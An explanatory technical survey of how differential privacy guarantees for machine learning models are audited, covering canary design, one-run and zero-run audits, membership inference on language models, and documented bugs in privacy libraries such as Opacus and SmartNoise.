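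The disagreement is partly about which attacks an audit should count. Cebere and colleagues argue that the accountant's guarantee holds for any sequence of clipped gradients. They assume that some training record could produce the sequence they craft, but leave open how to find one. Modi and colleagues consider attacks with artificial gradients often unrealistic, because the developer can usually prevent anyone from inserting such gradients.

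If an attack that uses only the final weights gives a lower bound equal to the accountant's ε, no proof can establish a smaller ε for that attacker in the same setting. If a gap persists, the attacker's true leakage could still be as high as the accountant's ε until someone proves a smaller upper bound for that attacker.

### Filtering out unusual records

Modi and colleagues' August 2026 paper shows how far the proven and measured figures can differ. They modified DP-SGD to repeatedly remove the most unusual training records. After each pass through the data, the software ranks the records in each class by the largest entry of their gradient and excludes the top few from the rest of the training. On CIFAR-10, it drops five records per class in each of 100 passes, or 10% of the data in total.

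The accountant's ε stays the same, because removing the highest-ranked records from two neighbouring datasets leaves two neighbouring datasets. Suppose the filter drops five records, including the canary. Without the canary, it would have dropped the sixth-ranked record instead, so the two filtered datasets still differ by only that record. This argument requires that each record's score depend only on the record and the privately trained model. If the score compared a record directly with the average of the others, adding one record could change many rankings at once.

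The next table gives the lower bounds on ε with and without the filter at a claimed ε of 10. Each bound comes from 200 models trained with the canary and 200 trained without it.

| Canary | CIFAR-10, ordinary DP-SGD | CIFAR-10, filtered | MNIST, ordinary DP-SGD | MNIST, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with the wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image altered to fool the classifier | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
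| Image along the direction of least variation | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

The filter reduced accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 further comparisons, which used different datasets, networks and claimed values of ε. The exception was a shopping classifier whose accuracy on test data fell by about 4.6 points.

The filter reduces the bound more completely in some audits than in others. Similar audits of the same CIFAR-10 network, with a blank image as the canary, gave bounds between 0 and 0.43 with the filter. A group of 500 mislabelled images remained detectable, and the filter lowered the bound for the whole group only from 3.54 to 2.67. All these figures use the threshold that worked best on the same scores used to calculate the bound. But a larger MNIST audit with a blank image set aside half of its 1,000 models to choose the threshold, and it still gave a bound of 2.31 without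 the filter and 0 with it.

Modi and colleagues tried to design an image that would evade the filter. They adjusted it over 50 rounds, penalising gradients large enough for the filter to detect. The best version stayed in training until about the 17th pass on average, compared with the sixth without the penalty, but the filter always removed it before training ended.

The filter failed against artificial gradients. In one attack, 500 canaries push the model in one direction and 600 slightly weaker ones push it back, so the two groups cancel out. The filter removes the 500 stronger canaries, leaving nothing to cancel the other 600. The measured group ε rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. These values describe hundreds of records together, so they don't contradict a guarantee of ε = 10 for one record. The researchers could not produce the same cancellation with ordinary inputs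 because they could not control the size of the gradients throughout training.

Modi and colleagues warn that their measured ε "is not a formal security guarantee against all possible privacy attacks". It describes how well a model withstands a particular set of attacks, and a new attack can raise it. They leave open whether the filtered training leaks less than the accountant's ε allows or whether current audits miss some of the leakage. Neither the proof nor the experiments would support publishing the near-zero figures as the model's ε.

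### Canaries for language models

A good canary for a language model must be unusual enough to stand out but similar enough to ordinary text for the model to learn it. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generate canaries with a language model. They ask it for a realistic company email and raise the temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable. At a temperature of 0.8, the emails read normally. At 2, they start sensibly but soon become incoherent, and at 3 they are close to a random mixture of words and scripts.

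In the main experiments, Mitchell and colleagues adapted Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to emails from the energy company Enron. They compared the generated emails as canaries with real Enron emails, random tokens, templates filled with invented personal details, and two designs from earlier papers. They used 6,000 canaries of each kind, putting half into the training data and keeping the other half for comparison. The attack score is the increase in a canary's log-probability during training.

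The high-temperature emails were the easiest to detect. For reconstruction, where the attacker supplies the first 50 tokens and tries to obtain the next 10, moderate temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 worked best. Random tokens were usually a poor choice, except when the model had enough capacity to memorise them.

The best temperature also depended on how much of the model the training could change. Mitchell and colleagues trained a smaller version, with one billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Emails at temperatures of 0.8 and 1 were easiest to detect when there were very few additional weights, and the best temperature rose to 1.5 and then to 2 as more were added. When they trained all the weights and repeated each canary ten times, random tokens and every generated canary above temperature 1 reached the maximum measurable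 μ of about 7.2.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested what an attacker can learn without access to the adapted model. They used the adapted model to write 100,000 synthetic emails, trained a second model on those emails, and looked for the original canaries in the second model. An earlier attack estimates a canary's probability by counting pairs of adjacent words or word pieces in the synthetic emails. The next table gives the estimated μ for both attacks when the original training data contained ten copies of each canary.

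| Canary | Counting adjacent pairs | Training a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Real Enron emails | 0.23 | 1.45 |
| Generated, temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Generated, temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 |
| Generated, temperature 3 | 0.18 | 2.52 |

Both attacks use the same synthetic emails, so the difference between the columns comes entirely from the score. An auditor who only counted pairs would have concluded that the emails revealed almost nothing. With three copies of each canary instead of ten, the highest estimate from a second model fell to 0.70.

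These μ values are estimates at the most favourable threshold, and they measure the exposure of several copies together. Most of the experiments also use models trained without differential privacy. The values are useful for comparing canaries but can't refute a guarantee for a single record.

Mitchell and colleagues ran a separate test with DP-SGD on the smaller model, using one copy of each canary and a noise multiplier of only about 0.004. If a record entered five batches, the theoretical μ would be about 572, which offers no meaningful protection. Even so, only the generated emails produced an estimate of μ above 1.35, the level at which an attacker can identify 75% of members with a 25% false positive rate. An auditor relying on the older kinds of canary could have mistaken the training for reasonably private.

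### Average risk and worst-case risk

Some privacy measures set a lower standard because they only limit how well an attacker does on typical records. Gaussian membership inference privacy, for example, uses the same family of curves as μ-GDP, but assumes that the record and the rest of the training data are drawn at random from a population. Differential privacy requires the limit to hold for every record and every possible set of other records. A small μ under the average-case definition therefore doesn't imply a small μ under differential privacy.

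Suppose a model completely exposes one training record in 100 and reveals nothing about the others. An attacker can flag every exposed record and guess at random on the rest. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker catches only about 2% of all members. An auditor who calculated μ from these average rates would get 0.27, which looks like strong privacy even though the exposed records have no protection.

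People with unusual records may face the greatest privacy risk. Modi and colleagues trained a classifier on coloured digits, with 75% of the images in each class in one colour and the rest in another. An audit with a canary in the common colour gave a lower bound on ε of 0.04, while a canary in the rare colour gave 1.15. Their filter also removed rare-colour images about four times as often as common-colour ones. When 0.5% of the images in each class had the rare colour, it removed all of them.

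## Can an outsider audit a model that is already deployed?

An outsider who downloads a finished model, or pays to query one, can't use most of the audits described above, because they require the auditor to intervene before or during training. The developer has already trained the model, only once and on data that nobody randomised.

The outsider also sees only one of the many models that the procedure might have produced. NIST illustrates the difficulty with two programs that both return 42. Only one adds noise on the correct scale, but either could have produced that number, so a single output can't show which program has the bug. A finished model is also a single output, but it gives the outsider far more information than one number because it responds to every record they submit.

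### What one model shows about its training procedure

Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Epsilon*, distinguish the leakage of a trained model from the leakage of the procedure that produced it. To measure the leakage of a model, they keep the model and its training set fixed and draw a record at random, either from the training set or from the wider population. For every threshold, they compare the share of each group on which the model's error is below the threshold. They call the model "empirically private" with parameters ε and δ if

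share of training records ≤ e^ε · share of population records + δ,

and if the same holds with the two groups exchanged. Their metric is a lower bound on this ε. Anyone who has records of both kinds can calculate it from the model's predictions.

Differential privacy instead fixes the record and lets the model vary. Negoescu and colleagues prove that the lower bound such an attack gives for the procedure is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(metric) over all the models the procedure might produce. Suppose one model in 100 has a metric of 5 and the others have 0. The average of e^(metric) is then about 2.5, and its logarithm is about 0.9. An outsider who held the leaky model would measure 5, although the attack supports a bound of at most about 0.9 for the procedure.

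When the researchers trained models without differential privacy on Purchase-100, a collection of shopping records, the metric rose from 2.48 after 10 passes through the data to 7.79 after 100. With differential privacy, it stayed below 1, whether they set ε to 1 or 100. The metric therefore showed clearly that the private models leaked less, but an auditor could not have used it to confirm which ε a developer had used.

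An auditor can refute a claim about the training procedure with only one model, as in a one-run audit, where coin flips decide which canaries enter the training set. An outsider's main problem is the lack of this random assignment, rather than having only one model to test.

### Old books and new books

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* proposes a way to audit without coin flips. The auditor collects some records the developer is known to have trained on and some the developer can't have used, then attacks the finished model with both. The researchers compare this to an observational study in medicine, where patients who took a drug may recover more often than those who didn't either because the drug helped or because they were healthier to begin with, a problem statisticians call confounding.

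Their main example is a model that gives the same output whatever its training data. Its output reveals nothing about that data, so its true ε is 0. Suppose the known members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023. A classifier can tell the two groups apart by vocabulary and topic, without using the model. If it sorts 90 of 100 books correctly, an auditor who treats the books as randomised canaries gets a lower bound on ε of about 1.6 and wrongly accuses the developer of a violation.

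A book's age can affect the attack's results even if the auditor never looks at dates. A language model trained mostly on older text will probably predict an older book it wasn't trained on better than a new one. An attack based on the model's error then labels older books as members, including those the developer never used.

### The zero-run audit

The method has five steps:

1. The auditor assembles known members and known non-members, usually in equal numbers.
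2. The auditor attacks the model, guesses "member" or "non-member" for the clearest cases and abstains on the rest.
3. The auditor trains a separate classifier to predict membership from the records alone. Its output for a record is the propensity score π, the probability that a record with these features is a member.
4. The auditor corrects the audit for whatever the propensity scores already explain.
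5. The auditor repeats the estimation on resampled data to allow for errors in the scores.

The classifier must not use the audited model's errors or internal values. Otherwise, it could treat real leakage as a difference between the two groups of records, and the correction would remove the evidence the auditor is looking for. The researchers instead describe each image or text with a public model unrelated to the audited one.

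The auditor can **correct by composition**, treating the records and the model as two releases whose privacy losses add up. If all propensity scores lie between 20% and 80%, a record alone gives the attacker odds of at most 4 to 1, which corresponds to an ε of ln 4, or 1.39. The auditor subtracts this from the measured bound. If the scores for the 100 books stayed within that range, the bound would fall from 1.6 to about 0.2.

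For Gaussian curves, the squares of the μ values add, as they do for the steps of a training run. The same range of propensity scores corresponds to a μ of 1.68. A claim of μ = 1 is therefore consistent with a total μ of up to √(1² + 1.68²), or about 1.96, and only a lower bound above that refutes the claim.

The correction is valid but subtracts more than necessary, because the most recognisable record determines the amount, even if members and non-members look alike almost everywhere else. The auditor can leave a small share of extreme records outside the range, but this makes δ larger.

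**Correction by conditioning.** The alternative treats each record separately. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a record is a member are the sum of two terms:

ln(π/(1 − π)) + the evidence from the model.

If δ = 0, the evidence from the model is at most ε in either direction. At a claimed ε of 1, a guess about a record with π = 50% is right with probability at most 73.1%, which is the usual limit in a one-run audit. For a record with π = 80%, the limit is 91.6%. To lower this limit to 73.1%, the auditor keeps each correct guess about such a record with probability 79.8% and otherwise counts it as a miss. The auditor can then compare the number of remaining correct guesses with the usual one-run limit.

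The version for trade-off curves discards more guesses. It keeps a guess with probability (1 − π)/π when π is above one half, and π/(1 − π) when it is below. This probability is 100% at π = 50%, 25% at 80% and about 1% at 99%. The sum of these probabilities over all guesses is the effective sample size, which indicates how much evidence is left. The attacker can allow for the losses by favouring guesses that are both confident and likely to be kept.

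Both corrections assume that the propensity scores are correct or overstate how recognisable the records are, but an auditor can only estimate these scores. The researchers therefore use a bootstrap to account for the uncertainty. They draw 600 samples with replacement from the classifier's training data, refit the classifier on each sample, recalculate the bound on μ and report the 2.5th percentile of the results. They allow another 2.5% probability of error for the audit itself, which gives 95% confidence overall.

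This confidence level is a weaker guarantee than a Clopper–Pearson bound's because it holds only approximately, for large samples, and under mathematical conditions that the researchers say can't be verified in practice. If the classifier misses a difference between the groups, resampling won't reveal it either. The researchers recommend publishing the classifier with the audit, so that a developer who disputes the result can try to build one that separates the groups better. If the developer succeeds, the original correction was too small.

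### How well the corrections worked

In the Gaussian experiment, the researchers flipped a coin to decide whether each of 20,000 records was a member, and released a noisy sum with a known μ of 2/3. They then gave some records an extra feature that hinted at membership, and repeated the audit with more frequent and more reliable hints. When half of the records carried a hint, for example, the hints were right 88% of the time. The noisy sum did not change, so μ stayed at 2/3.

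The uncorrected lower bound eventually rose above the true μ, while both corrected bounds stayed below it. The composition method soon detected almost no privacy leakage. The conditional method remained informative with moderately strong hints and lost power only with the strongest.

The other two experiments used trained models. For CIFAR-10, the researchers generated 104,000 artificial images with a diffusion model and selected 50,000 that matched the variety and difficulty of the real ones. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2-small and used passages from a second GPT-2-small as non-members. In both cases, the propensity classifiers ranked a random real example above a random artificial one 64% to 68% of the time, so the groups differed but overlapped considerably. The table gives the range of lower bounds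 across classifiers.

| Audited model | Training | Corrected lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Pretrained, one new layer trained | 0.03–0.08 |
| Image classifier | Pretrained, larger new classifier on top | 0.59–0.65 |
| Image classifier | Pretrained, all weights trained | 0.43–0.51 |
| Image classifier | All weights trained from scratch | 0.58–0.62 |
| GPT-2-small | 37 passes through the data | 0.17–0.21 |
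| GPT-2-small | 75 passes | 0.50–0.58 |
| GPT-2-small | 150 passes | 0.67–0.76 |

The choice of classifier made little difference. For GPT-2-small, the bound rose as the model overfitted, even though the records stayed the same, which suggests that the audit was measuring memorisation. Without the correction, the three bounds would have been 0.73, 1.40 and 1.86, roughly two and a half to four times the corrected values. After 75 passes, an auditor who skipped the correction would have rejected a claim of μ = 1 on evidence that came largely from the difference in the texts.

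The image classifiers also show that passing an audit is weak evidence of privacy. The researchers trained them without clipping or noise, so they had no privacy guarantee, yet none of the bounds would contradict a claim of μ = 1. The bounds fall short partly because of the one-run calculation that the method builds on and partly because the attacks use only the model's error.

### Where clean non-members come from

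No correction helps if the known members and non-members have nothing in common. Suppose every known member is an old book and every known non-member is a new one. One model recognises all old books, whatever its training data. Another recognises all old books and also any new book in its training set. The second model violates differential privacy completely, but both models behave identically on these records. The researchers use this example to prove that no valid audit can detect such a violation. They also tested a pairing from an earlier memorisation study, with Enron emails as members and spam as non-members. Classifiers told the emails and spam apart almost perfectly, and the corrected bound was zero.

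If the developer randomly set aside part of the data before training, members and non-members come from the same source, and the auditor can use the ordinary one-run calculation. But the label "test set" doesn't guarantee this. iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, has a test set from the same camera locations as its training set, yet classifiers could still distinguish the two with a ranking accuracy of up to 85%, and the correction left an effective sample of only 14%.

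Even a truly random split can give a misleading result. iWildCam contains series of nearly identical frames of one animal. If a series is divided between the training and test sets, a model that has memorised the training frames will also do well on the test frames, and the audit will report too little leakage. A developer who knows the test records in advance can produce the same effect by training on them or on close copies.

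Text written after the training date can't have been in the training set, and the developer can't have prepared for it. But it also differs from the training data in date, so an attack may detect the date rather than membership.

**Generated records.** PANORAMIA (Kazmi et al., 2024) trains a generative model on known members and uses its output as non-members. Records that look realistic to a person can still carry traces of the generator. When the zero-run researchers reproduced PANORAMIA's artificial CIFAR-10 images, classifiers ranked a real image above an artificial one 91.5% to 97.5% of the time. The real and artificial images overlapped too little to give a meaningful bound, so the researchers had to develop their own images for the experiment above. Emails are harder to imitate because real ones quote each other and share names and threads, while a generator usually writes each message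 separately.

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by using records that were random from the start. Web pages and program code contain many strings such as cryptographic hashes (fixed-length codes computed from a file), shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. Anyone who knows the format can generate as many new ones as needed, and someone who doesn't know the original file can't tell a real hash from an invented one. The GitHub part of the Pile's training data contains 13,182 of these strings, and even the heavily filtered Dolma collection has thousands.

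### Guessing which hash is real

Rossi and colleagues place each real identifier among c − 1 invented ones and let the attack pick the most likely member. If the training procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and δ = 0 under the replace-one definition, the attack is right with probability at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε).

With ε = 2, this limit is 88% for two candidates, where luck alone gives 50%, and 19% for 32 candidates, where luck gives 3%. Each correct answer is therefore stronger evidence when there are more candidates, as in Mahloujifar and colleagues' variant, which uses several versions of each canary. With 197 identifiers and δ = 0, a flawless attack could prove that ε is at least about 4.2 with two candidates and 7.6 with 32.

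To test the method against known guarantees, the researchers used DP-SGD to fine-tune open language models from the Pythia family on 197 identifiers. The table gives the average lower bounds on ε for the one-billion-parameter model at δ = 10⁻⁴.

| Claimed ε | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
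| No privacy | 0.98 | 2.33 | 3.78 |

More candidates improved the bounds in every row, but the bounds barely change with the claimed ε. A developer who promised ε = 5 would pass easily even after delivering ε = 100 or adding no noise at all, since the bound without noise, 3.78, is still below 5. Rossi and colleagues also report the better of two attack scores, which tends to raise the bounds slightly. A developer whose ε refers to adding or removing a record could object that the ε for replacing one may be up to twice as large.

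The invented strings must match the format of the real ones exactly. In tests that deliberately used the wrong format, such as the wrong mix of upper and lower case, the method reported training data where there was none. With correctly formatted strings, attacks on identifiers outside the training set did no better than chance, as they should.

An auditor can also use random strings to test whether a developer trained on a certain collection at all. With 100 identifiers from each collection, Rossi and colleagues correctly recognised every training collection they tried for the Pythia and OLMo models, with no false positives on held-out collections. This test can reveal undeclared training data, but it gives no value for ε. It also can't supply the known members for a zero-run audit, because the auditor has to establish membership independently of the attack. VaultGemma's weights are public,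 but an outsider would still need Google to disclose which hashes were in the training data.

### What an interface hides

The attacks above need the model's error on a record, or at least its confidence in the right answer. Many commercial services return only a label or a piece of text. Some attacks work with only a label, such as the one described earlier that checks 18 altered copies of an image, but they need more queries and lose information.

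An auditor who sees only generated text is worse off, because they would have to estimate a passage's probability by counting how often it appears. A continuation of ten tokens, each with a probability of one half, appears about once in 1,000 attempts. A typical 64-token passage would almost never appear, whether or not the developer trained on it.

Outsiders also lack reference models, which stronger attacks use to estimate how hard a record is for a model that was not trained on it. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, use similar records instead. They compare the model's confidence in an image with its confidence in related test images or in variations from an image generator. If the model is much more confident about the original, that image was probably in its training data. The variations must not be too different from the original,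 but they must not be too close either, because a model that has memorised an image is also confident about near-copies of it.

This method outperformed the attack from Steinke and colleagues' one-run audit in most tests on three image collections, and it required no further training. It still needs confidence values. Querying the neighbours on an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before it had memorised much) strengthened the attack further, but developers rarely publish such copies.

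A filter on the service makes an audit harder to interpret, whether or not it finds a leak. If a provider blocks answers that look like memorised text, a low attack score may reflect the filter rather than the model, and anyone who later obtains the weights can bypass the filter. If the filter works by comparing answers with the training data, its refusals reveal what the data contain. An audit could then find a real leak in the service even though the training procedure satisfied its privacy guarantee.

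### Official guidance and the unit of the claim

The main official guidance in the United States is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which NIST drafted in 2023 and finalized in March 2025. NIST's slides on the draft say it is meant for managers, software engineers, policymakers and data scientists. They explain that the document covers the parts of a guarantee one by one, and that "evaluating a guarantee requires considering all aspects". The slides list faulty algorithms among the main hazards, warn that implementation bugs are easy to introduce and hard to detect, and recommend well-tested libraries. A buyer without access to the training can at least start by asking which library the developer used.

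The easiest mistake for an outside auditor is to test the wrong protected unit. Outsiders think in terms of books, articles or people, but a developer may have promised protection for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, as Google did for VaultGemma. A book of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 such sequences. If the procedure were μ-GDP with μ = 0.1 for one sequence, the guarantee for the whole book would be only μ = 9.8, which would allow an attacker to tell almost perfectly whether the book was in the training data. An attack that identified books without error would therefore not contradict the claim.

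A developer may instead promise protection for all of a user's data together. The same limit then applies to a user with only one record, so an attack on single records that exceeds the limit refutes the claim. A weak result, however, is little evidence about users with hundreds of records. Repeated random strings can cause a similar mismatch. A popular hash may appear in dozens of documents, so an auditor should look for identifiers that occur only once, or adjust the claim for the number of copies.

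### What the developer would have to provide

Most of these obstacles disappear if the developer cooperates, ideally before training begins.

| What the developer provides | What it allows the auditor to do |
|---|---|
| A random set of records held back from training | Compare members and non-members without propensity scores |
| Places in the training data for the auditor's canaries | Run a one-run audit with real coin flips |
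| A list of included records, with the number of copies | Establish membership without relying on the attack, and test the right unit |
| Errors or token probabilities for submitted records | Use stronger attacks than labels or text permit |
| Saved checkpoints, or the noisy updates themselves | Calibrate the scores, or test the noise step by step |
| Training code, settings and logs | Check the sampling, the noise and the inputs to the privacy accountant |

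The random held-out set is the cheapest item. It takes a few lines of code before training and can't be recreated afterwards.

Canaries give stronger evidence, but the auditor has to keep some control over them. If the auditor flips the coins and hands over only the canaries that came up heads, the developer never sees the others and can't train on them. The developer could still secretly drop the canaries it receives, and the model would then pass because it wasn't trained on them. To rule this out, the auditor needs logs of which records entered which batches, and some way to confirm that the released weights came from the logged run.

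## Which false guarantees have audits exposed, and which can they miss?

In February 2022, a new private training method lost its guarantee in the same month that its inventors published it. Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, reported 98.7% accuracy on the MNIST digits at ε = 0.07. In its most accurate setting, their released code reached 98.9% with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Researchers at Google audited this setting in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, looking only at finished models:

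1. They gave 25 MNIST test images wrong labels, attacked 1,000 models trained with each one, and kept the image that was easiest to detect.
2. They trained 2,000 more models to choose a threshold for the model's error on that image, then discarded all the models trained so far.
3. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus the image.

The attack answered "member" for 174 of the models trained without the image and 4,922 of those trained with it. If ε were really 0.21, the second count could be only about 216 at that false positive rate. The results gave a lower bound on ε of 2.79, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers note that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence.

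They then read the code to find the cause. The method clips signals inside the network instead of finished gradients, and the clipping limits determine how far one record can move the sum. But the software averages the error over a batch of 4,096 records, which divides each record's signal by 4,096 before the code clips it. One record could still move the batch gradient by the full limit, but the code set the noise for a movement of only 1/4,096 of that limit, so it added far too little. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and began increasing the noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate.

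With noise 4,096 times too small, the true ε was probably far above 2.79. The attack identified only one member in 20, so it could refute the claim but not show how large the true ε was.

### Three faults planted in DP-SGD

Nasr and colleagues built three faulty versions of DP-SGD, each with a claimed ε of 1.27, to see which calculations would expose them. They had white-box access, tested single updates and put an artificial gradient into every batch.

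In one version, the code averages the gradients before clipping them. A record with a very long gradient can then dominate the average, although the noise is only large enough to hide a contribution that makes up a small share of it. Every method detected this violation. The methods that don't use the Gaussian curve gave bounds below 10, which might pass for a weak guarantee, while the Gaussian method gave more than 35, which is no guarantee. The number of observations caps the other methods' bounds at much lower values.

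Another version draws its noise from a random number generator with only 100 possible seeds, so only 100 noise patterns can occur. The official differential privacy example for JAX, a numerical library from Google, once had a similar error: it reused a seed for different parts of the model. The Gaussian route detected the 100-seed violation, as did an older method that puts a confidence interval directly on the ratio of the two rates. The direct formula missed it with both Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals. A likely reason is that 100 values leave gaps and abrupt edges where a bell curve would be smooth. At some thresholds the attack then makes fewer errors than the claimed curve allows, even though the ratio of the rates stays modest. The resulting ε is not the true one, because the noise is no longer Gaussian and an attacker who knew the 100 patterns could do much better.

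The last version adds too little noise. The Gaussian route exposed it once the true ε had risen to 1.57, while the other methods still missed it at 2.17. The claim corresponds to a μ of about 0.33, and a true ε of 2.17 corresponds to about 0.54. At the higher μ and a false positive rate of 5%, the best attack catches 13.5% of the canaries, but the claimed Gaussian curve permits only 9.5%. The direct formula converts the same rates into an ε of 1.0, which is below the claim no matter how many observations the auditor collects.

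The detection at 1.57 is less certain than the other results because the violation is small and Nasr and colleagues chose thresholds using the same observations they counted. With a threshold fixed in advance, an auditor would need roughly 5,000 observations of each kind for a 50% chance of detecting the violation.

### Faults inside the libraries

A black-box audit can show that a program leaks too much, but not which line is wrong. Cebere and colleagues built a grey-box tool for their audit of 12 open-source libraries. It needs access to the source code, and it works like an ordinary software test:

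1. Run the program on one dataset and record every call to a function that adds noise, including its input, its output and the state of the random number generator.
2. Run the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, and make each noise function return the output recorded earlier.
3. Check that the parts of the program that should not depend on private data behave identically in both runs. A difference means that private data reached them without any noise.
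4. Compare the inputs to each noise function. If they lie further apart than the sensitivity stated in the code, the noise is too small.

This takes two runs instead of thousands. If the auditor doesn't trust the noise functions themselves, the tool also samples each one separately, estimates its privacy loss and adds up the results.

| Library | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Removes outliers, then computes from the original data | One outlier can shift the result without limit |
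| Synthcity | The formula for the noise can give zero | The program publishes an exact value |
| Diffprivlib | Uses only the lower limit of a feature to calculate the sensitivity | Too little noise, or none |
| Private-PGM | Understates the sensitivity of a score, which is 4 | Too little noise |
| MOSTLY AI | Two steps each spend ε, but the program counts one | The true cost is 2ε |
| dpmm | Reads the range of each column from the private data | One extreme record changes the possible outputs |
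| Opacus | Calculates a divisor from the private size of the dataset | The updates reveal the size |

Most of these findings don't include a measured ε to compare with the claimed one. The evidence is a broken rule that a developer can check in the code, such as an input that changed by 4 when the program allowed for less. The original research code for Private-PGM had the correct value, but someone apparently lost it when moving the method into the library. Cebere and colleagues also found an error in SmartNoise SQL that overstates the privacy loss, which reduces accuracy without putting anyone's privacy at risk.

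The auditors found no violations in JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy or PipelineDP. They stopped testing each implementation at the first fault, so their list of faults is incomplete. They reported the faults to the maintainers under a 60-day embargo and planned to add the responses to their paper.

### Wrong settings in a single run

Auditors can also detect some faults from a single training run. Agrawal and colleagues trained image classifiers with a claimed ε of 8 and introduced three errors modelled on documented ones. With white-box access, they compared their Gaussian one-run statistic with two earlier one-run methods.

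| Training | True ε | Steinke and colleagues' method | Mahloujifar and colleagues' method | Agrawal and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Sampling rate twice the stated one | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Noise set for half the clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |

Only bounds above 8 expose a violation. Steinke and colleagues' method detects none of the three errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues' detects two, and the Gaussian statistic detects all three. These errors change the mean or spread of the canary scores but leave their distribution close to a bell curve, which favours a method that assumes that shape. A fault that distorted the shape, such as the 100 seeds, would be a harder test.

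### A dispute about the division step

Software can follow a published algorithm exactly and still break its privacy guarantee if the proof covers a different algorithm. Wang and colleagues argue that this has happened with many versions of DP-SGD, because the proof covers only the noisy sum, which the software then divides.

Suppose the software divides by the expected batch size, which is q times the number of records N. Adding one record makes the divisor slightly larger and the noise in every weight slightly narrower, by a factor of N/(N + 1). No single weight reveals the change, but an attacker who sees the update of n weights can estimate the width of the noise very precisely. For large n and N, detecting the change is about as easy as telling apart two bell curves with

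μ ≈ √(2n)/N.

With 60,000 records and 1.5 million weights, μ is only about 0.03 per update, but 1,000 updates bring it to 0.9.

Recent versions of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, round the divisor down to a whole number. Most neighbouring datasets then have the same divisor, so the usual proof applies. But at a sampling rate of 0.005, the divisor is 299 for 59,999 records and 300 for 60,000. That relative change is 200 times as large as it would be without rounding, and a single update of the same model has a μ of about 5.7. This breaks the guarantee, which must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

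Wang and colleagues tested the argument on single updates from four published methods. They used white-box access, neighbouring datasets of four and five images, and 10,000 trials for each result. The noise multiplier was 10, so the claimed guarantee for one update was at most μ = 0.1. All four methods leaked more than their claimed curves allowed. The researchers rebuilt three of the methods on an older version of Opacus that matched the published descriptions, so those three results apply to the published algorithms, not the developers' released code.

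The experiments don't show what happens with realistic datasets, because the audit then takes too much computation. An earlier bug report to Opacus described the problem for small datasets, where the accountant gave an ε of about 1.2 and the audit gave about 2.5, but it described the accounting as tight for large ones. Wang and colleagues dispute this last point on theoretical grounds. Cebere and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the fault remained unpatched more than two years after the report.

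How much this matters depends on whether the dataset's size is secret. The divisor reveals only the number of records, so an attacker can use it to conclude that a certain person's record is present only if they know all the other records. The problem disappears under replace-one or zero-out protection, which keeps the size fixed. Add-or-remove protection requires hiding the size too, which a developer can do by fixing the divisor in advance without using the data.

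### Faults that audits miss

Earlier audits of DP-SGD missed the division problem because they tested the noisy sum before the software divided it. Many also used a score computed only along the canary's direction, but most of this leak is in the width of the noise in all the other directions.

An audit can also miss a fault if its canary bypasses the faulty part of the software. In Nasr and colleagues' step-by-step audit, the canary skips the sampler. Agrawal and colleagues detected a doubled sampling rate because their canaries went through the sampler like any other record.

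Audits have more difficulty detecting when a model was trained on shuffled batches but the accountant assumes independent sampling. In a pass of 1,000 batches, independent sampling leaves out a given record about 37% of the time, while shuffling uses it exactly once. The guarantee is harder to calculate for shuffling because the batches depend on one another. When Google Research compared the noise that each kind of batch requires, it had only a lower bound for shuffling.

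Replacing sampling with shuffling would barely change the Gaussian one-run statistic. In Agrawal and colleagues' setting, a canary contributes its signal about 205 times on average with either method, and shuffling would reduce the spread of the scores by only about half a percent. The audit would therefore report almost the same ε even if shuffling weakened the guarantee.

Some privacy loss happens outside the run that the auditor tests. Suppose a developer trains 20 models on the private data with different learning rates, each with μ = 0.5, and publishes the one that does best on public test data. The proven guarantee for the 20 runs together is weaker, at μ = √20 × 0.5, or about 2.2. The published model may reveal less than that, but the developer can't claim 0.5, because the private data influenced which model the developer chose. An auditor who repeats only the training with the chosen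 learning rate misses any privacy loss from the selection. To test the whole procedure, the auditor would have to repeat the search with and without the canary, which takes 20 times as much computation.

Other faults appear only with particular data or settings. The SmartNoise fault requires an outlier, and the Synthcity fault requires a certain combination of settings. Several libraries also mishandled infinite values or the marker NaN ("not a number"). NaN can slip through clipping because every comparison with it comes out false. An auditor who plants a mislabelled photograph will trigger none of these faults. Audits can also miss rare failures. If a program exposes a record in one run out of 10,000, an audit with 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing it.

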